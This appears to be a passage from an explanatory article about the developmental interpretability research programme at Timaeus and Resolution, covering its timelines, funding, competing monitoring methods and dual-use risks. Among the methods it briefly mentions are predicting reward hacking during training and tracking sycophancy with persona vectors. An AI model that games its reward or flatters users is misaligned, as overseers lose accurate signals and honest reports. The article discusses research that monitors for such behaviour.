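According to Arb Research, company leaders expected AI to do all AI research by dates ranging from mid-2027 to some time between 2028 and 2035. Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years. The program has moved more slowly than planned. Timaeus intended to reach models with tens of billions of parameters during 2025, but in September 2026 Wang and colleagues computed susceptibilities for a reward model with 9 billion. Resolution wrote at its launch that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale.

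Meanwhile, other methods already do parts of the job. Barez and colleagues describe several:

- Researchers have used signals such as the reward model's uncertainty to predict reward hacking later in training. The predictions scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- By fine-tuning small models, researchers have predicted whether a capability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.
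- Persona vectors, directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, can track unwanted changes during fine-tuning and flag the data likely to cause them.

None of these requires posterior sampling. But Barez and colleagues know of no published system that monitors a large training run, intervenes when something goes wrong and checks the result, so the role intended for developmental interpretability is still unfilled. They also describe the program's main aim as scientific explanation rather than prediction or intervention, which may partly explain its limited record on forecasting.

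Resolution is trying to make up for the shortage of time with money and automation. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. That is far more than Timaeus had, but it has to support several research areas, and Resolution plans to spend its computing budget on small and medium experiments, with no large training runs. At the higher estimate above, measuring every head of one frontier checkpoint would cost most of the base grant.

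Resolution expects AI systems to do much of the research, and argues that theory makes this safer because a proof and an experiment can each catch errors that the other misses. Automation could considerably speed up a program whose bottlenecks include hard algebraic geometry and thousands of unlabeled structures. Resolution isn't confident that it will work in time, since mistakes in judgment about which questions to pursue are hard to catch.

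### Could the theory speed up dangerous AI?

A better understanding of how data shape a network could help developers build more capable models as well as safer ones. In his talk, Hoogland described alignment techniques as ordinary training techniques applied to different data. Patterning, for example, can target any set of benchmark losses, so a developer could aim it at programming ability as easily as at style bias.

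Murfet told AXRP that the size of this risk depends on whether building dangerous systems requires deep new ideas. If it doesn't, the theory adds little danger, because laboratories will get there without it. But the theory could help progress resume if it stalls until someone understands learning better. He leaned toward the first possibility, since deep learning had advanced with almost no theory while alignment seemed to need some. He said he would reconsider if capabilities plateaued, and admitted that he had no systematic way to weigh the tradeoff.

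There is little sign that the theory has contributed to AI capabilities so far. Automating alignment research is a more immediate concern, because the same tools may speed up other AI research. Theorists who joined Resolution raised this concern in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Their best guess was that Resolution would use existing capabilities and avoid automation research that might improve general-purpose ones, but they didn't want their joining to count as an endorsement of all its other work.
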